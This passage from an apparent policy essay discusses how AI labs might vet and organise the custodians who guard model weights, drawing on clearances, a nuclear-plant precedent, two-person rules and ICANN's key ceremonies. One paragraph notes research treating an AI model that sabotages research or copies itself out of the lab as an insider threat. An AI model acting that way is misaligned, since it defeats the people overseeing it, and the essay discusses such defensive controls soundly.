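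A government adjudicator has no stake in a model launch, which removes the worst conflict of interest in private vetting, but the government has its own interests. NSPM-11, a June 2026 presidential memorandum on AI in national security, directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, as far as the law allows. If a lab's custodians held clearances through such a contract, those clearances could end with it, because a clearance needs a sponsor. A lab in a dispute with the government might then have to choose between conceding and running its most secure systems without approved staff. Any partnership should therefore let existing custodians stay in place for a fixed period, perhaps a year, after a contract ends.

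Under Executive Order 12968, an agency that denies someone a clearance must generally explain why, let the person reply, and offer an appeal to a panel. The agency can withhold information if disclosing it would damage national security, and US courts rarely second-guess the decision. Few private employers offer even this much. A lab using the private scheme would benefit from copying the procedure, because custodians who know they can answer an accusation have less reason to hide an awkward fact.

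The mixed version looks the most promising for labs with many foreign researchers. Just Security proposes that the government keep sensitive counterintelligence findings to itself and give the lab only a recommendation about access. This would ease the problem with California's reporting law. Just Security also suggests that Congress override such state procedures only for a narrow set of sensitive AI jobs.

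A recommendation without reasons is nearly impossible to contest. If an agency advises against a Chinese-born candidate because it has confused her uncle with an official of the same name, she can't correct the mistake, and the lab can't see that there is one. No security chief will overrule the warning, so in practice the agency has decided the case without the appeal that its own employees would get. A reviewer with a clearance, who works for neither the lab nor the agency, should be able to read the file and hear from her. Without that review, the mixed version would be as secretive as the government path and would protect candidates as weakly as the private one.

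### What the US government has offered

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) is the most concrete federal offer so far. It gives the Secretaries of War and Energy, the Director of National Intelligence and the head of the National Security Agency 120 days to develop partnerships with willing companies to protect the most advanced American AI. These partnerships "may include" help with personnel vetting, along with shared threat intelligence and joint exercises in attacking AI systems.

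That wording lets the agencies meet the deadline with threat briefings and no vetting. The memorandum depends on available funding and gives companies no right to demand anything. According to Just Security, the president issued it about a week before the June 12 letter to Anthropic, so the 120 days ran out in early October 2026. It is unclear whether any vetting program has followed.

The memorandum also directs officials to start setting up a strategic reserve of AI specialists from outside government who could help with national security problems. If some of those specialists work at labs and receive clearances for the reserve, a few custodians might get government vetting. But a clearance for occasional government work wouldn't automatically entitle the lab to see the vetting file or to learn about problems that appeared later.

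Intelligence legislation in Congress calls for an "AI Security Playbook" on protecting advanced AI from theft and espionage, according to ClearanceJobs. The legislation covers model weights, insider threats, counterintelligence and the adjudication of clearances, and directs the Director of National Intelligence to consult AI developers. A playbook could spare each lab from writing its own standard for custodians, but it wouldn't give labs access to any records they can't see now.

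Nevo goes further on screening in a proposal published by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. He wants the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency to develop a screening process for AI staff with access to sensitive systems. The process would have to be quick enough not to severely disrupt hiring, and he accepts that it may require exceptions to employment law. He argues that companies won't pay for enough security on their own because they bear only part of the harm from a theft and are at a disadvantage if their competitors spend less.

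Nevo cites nuclear power as a precedent, and it is a good one. Since 1986, federal law has required nuclear plant operators to send workers' fingerprints to the FBI before giving them unescorted access. The operator receives the criminal record and makes the decision itself. Federal rules require it to tell people why it refused them and to offer an impartial review. Workers don't have to be US citizens. A similar law for AI labs would leave responsibility with the employer and give labs access to at least one important set of records. It wouldn't by itself tell labs what the intelligence agencies know, so for custodians it would need to be combined with something like Just Security's recommendations.

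### Systems that don't depend on one trusted person

Some security specialists would put less effort into finding perfectly trustworthy people and more into building systems that no single person can compromise. Nevo wants labs to harden every interface to the model weights, including those insiders use, so that nobody acting alone can copy or alter the weights. Dual authorization and limits on outbound data are examples of this approach.

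A rough calculation shows why requiring two custodians to act together is attractive. If each of a lab's ten custodians has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working for an attacker, and any of them can take the weights alone, the chance that the lab is exposed is about 1 in 100. A test as good as the one in the council's example would lower that to about 1 in 420. Requiring two custodians would lower it to about 1 in 22,000 with no change in vetting. Combining the test with the two-custodian requirement would lower it to about 1 in 390,000.

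These figures assume the custodians are independent of each other, which they might not be. An attacker who has recruited one custodian can ask her which colleague is in debt. She might also not need a dishonest partner. If an honest colleague would approve her request unread one time in ten, the chance of a successful theft rises from 1 in 22,000 to roughly 1 in 1,000. The colleague who scanned Ding's badge shows how easily someone will do a small favor without asking what it is for.

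Doubling the number of custodians from ten to twenty, perhaps because a lab needs more escorts, raises the chance of having two dishonest custodians about fourfold, to 1 in 5,300. Before adding custodians, the lab should ask whether better tools could reduce the work that requires one.

In the most ambitious designs, even the people who run the machines can't read the weights. Thiergart and colleagues call for AI chips that decrypt the weights only inside the chip, run only code with an approved signature, and block access from the host computer. An administrator with full control of the host would then see only encrypted data, which would remove much of the risk that administrators pose.

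Such hardware doesn't fully exist yet. The March draft reports that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on a protected area of the host's main processor for some of these functions, and that manufacturers' security claims exclude physical attacks. It also describes an unsolved problem in which someone combines permitted operations to extract data that none would reveal alone. Chipmakers need years to add security features, so a lab can't wait for them before choosing custodians.

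Even if the chips worked perfectly, a lab would still have to trust the people who approve the code they run and set up the signing keys. A lab that no longer needs to trust its administrators with the weights may need to trust three people on the signing team completely, and it should rate and vet those jobs accordingly. The approach also does little to protect research methods, because a lab can't split a researcher's understanding of how to train a model between two people, as it can a cryptographic key.

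Unlike background checks, technical limits also apply to AI models. Thiergart and colleagues treat a model that might sabotage research or copy itself out of the lab as a separate kind of insider threat, and they note that the defenses against it overlap heavily with those against foreign states. For example, a lab can require a second approval for the model's requests and cap how much data it can move.

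A lab should therefore assume its vetting will fail for one custodian and design the system to withstand that failure. Vetting is still worthwhile because the design fails if two of the ten custodians work together.

### The first custodians

Under the SL5 draft, anyone who isn't a custodian needs a custodian to escort them in a Red Zone and to approve any operation they perform on the weights. But a lab has no custodians on the day it adopts these rules, and the draft leaves open who should approve the first ones.

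The chief security officer, who also certifies the building under the draft, is the obvious candidate to pick the first custodian, but nobody has vetted that officer to SenL-5 either. A dishonest officer, or one who picked the wrong first custodian, could fill the whole group with people who then approve each other's requests. The Task Force already asks whether a company's certification of its own secure facilities means much, and the same doubt applies when a company certifies its own custodians.

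A lab could hire people who recently held a high government clearance. They have been through a government investigation, which provides some assurance, and they tend to understand security rules. However, the lab can't read the old file, the clearance may have lapsed, and nearly all of these people are US citizens. An intelligence service that recruited someone during a government career would also benefit if that person moved to an AI lab.

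It would be better for outsiders to vet the first custodians, who will influence the choice of all the later ones. A government agency would provide the strongest check, if one is willing. If not, the lab could hire two screening firms that don't share their work, have an outside panel decide each case, and put the security chief and the vetting team through the same process. These steps wouldn't give a private lab access to intelligence files, but they would prevent one bad judgment from determining the whole group.

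A lab should choose and vet its first custodians before it moves any protected weights into the enclave. During the months of vetting, they can practice with the weights of a public model, escort one another through an empty building and learn to refuse bad requests. If one of them fails vetting, the lab has lost nothing secret. Once vetting is finished, the lab should move the real weights in with the whole group present, so that no pair of custodians is alone with the weights before the logging and the outbound limits are working.

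The lab also needs enough custodians. Applying the two-person rule around the clock would take 336 custodian-hours a week, more than eight people could cover at 40 hours each, even without holidays or illness. A group of ten would barely be enough. If the rule applies only while someone is inside, and the lab opens the room for 50 hours a week, three custodians could cover it, but one resignation would close the room for part of the week.

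Another difficulty is that Top Secret vetting often takes longer than the six months in which the Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5. A lab that hopes to use the government path therefore has to start vetting custodians well before it knows whether it will need them. Vetting them early costs little compared with building a hardened data center, and they can do other security work in the meantime.

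### The keys to the internet's root zone

A group of named people already guards the master key for the internet's domain name system, which translates names such as example.com into network addresses. The key is irreplaceable, or nearly so. It signs the keys that protect the top of the system, so anyone who stole it could forge answers that computers all over the world would accept as genuine.

The *Root Zone KSK Operator Personnel Security Policy* (2025), from ICANN's affiliate Public Technical Identifiers, defines the "Trusted Roles" involved in guarding the root zone's key signing key. They include the people who run the key ceremonies, the internal witnesses, those who control the safes, and those who hold what is needed to use or recover the key. One manager approves access to the facilities and reviews the list of key management roles every year. A lab could do the same for its custodians,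 and a short list is much easier to keep accurate than a permission group with 200 members.

The vetting is surprisingly light. It covers criminal history, professional references and credit, and is repeated at least every five years. The organization must normally consider rejecting a person on any of ten listed grounds, which range from a pattern of bad debts to a failure to disclose. Staff must discuss a worrying result with the person. Where national law prevents a particular check, the organization may ask for professional references instead, and applicants also sign a declaration about their past 15 years. This approach is one answer, already in use, to the SL5 Task Force's question about equivalent screening for people outside the United States, but it is far too weak to stop an intelligence service by itself.

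The system can rely on light vetting because it gives each person little power. In 2010 ICANN chose 21 volunteers from the technical community in many countries. None worked for ICANN, for Verisign, the company that helps run the root zone, or for the US government department that then oversaw the zone. ICANN assigned seven volunteers to each of two secure sites, and at least three of a site's seven must attend before anyone can use the key there. The other seven hold the pieces needed for recovery. ICANN streams the ceremonies online, so the public can check that everyone follows the script.

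ICANN also avoided the start-up problem by creating the key at the first ceremony, in front of the people who would guard it. The first holders therefore had nothing to steal while ICANN was choosing them. A lab can't do quite the same with a model it has already trained, but it can come close by moving the weights into an empty enclave in front of the full group.

ICANN's volunteers, however, fly in only a few times a year to run a planned procedure, while a lab uses its weights continuously for research and for serving customers. A lab also can't broadcast its security operations as ICANN does. And ICANN can replace the root key, as it did in 2018, but a lab can't make stolen weights useless by replacing them. A lab therefore needs much stronger vetting than ICANN does for the people who work near the weights every day.

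The model suits rare operations. A lab might export a full set of weights, raise the outbound limit or change a master key only a few times a year. It could require three of seven custodians to approve each of these operations, and several of the seven could be people who don't work for the lab and wouldn't profit from a launch. Custodians wouldn't need to see the weights or any research, so the lab could choose them from several countries without giving them access to anything worth stealing. A spy who had spent years becoming a custodian would still have to persuade at least one stranger to approve exporting the weights.
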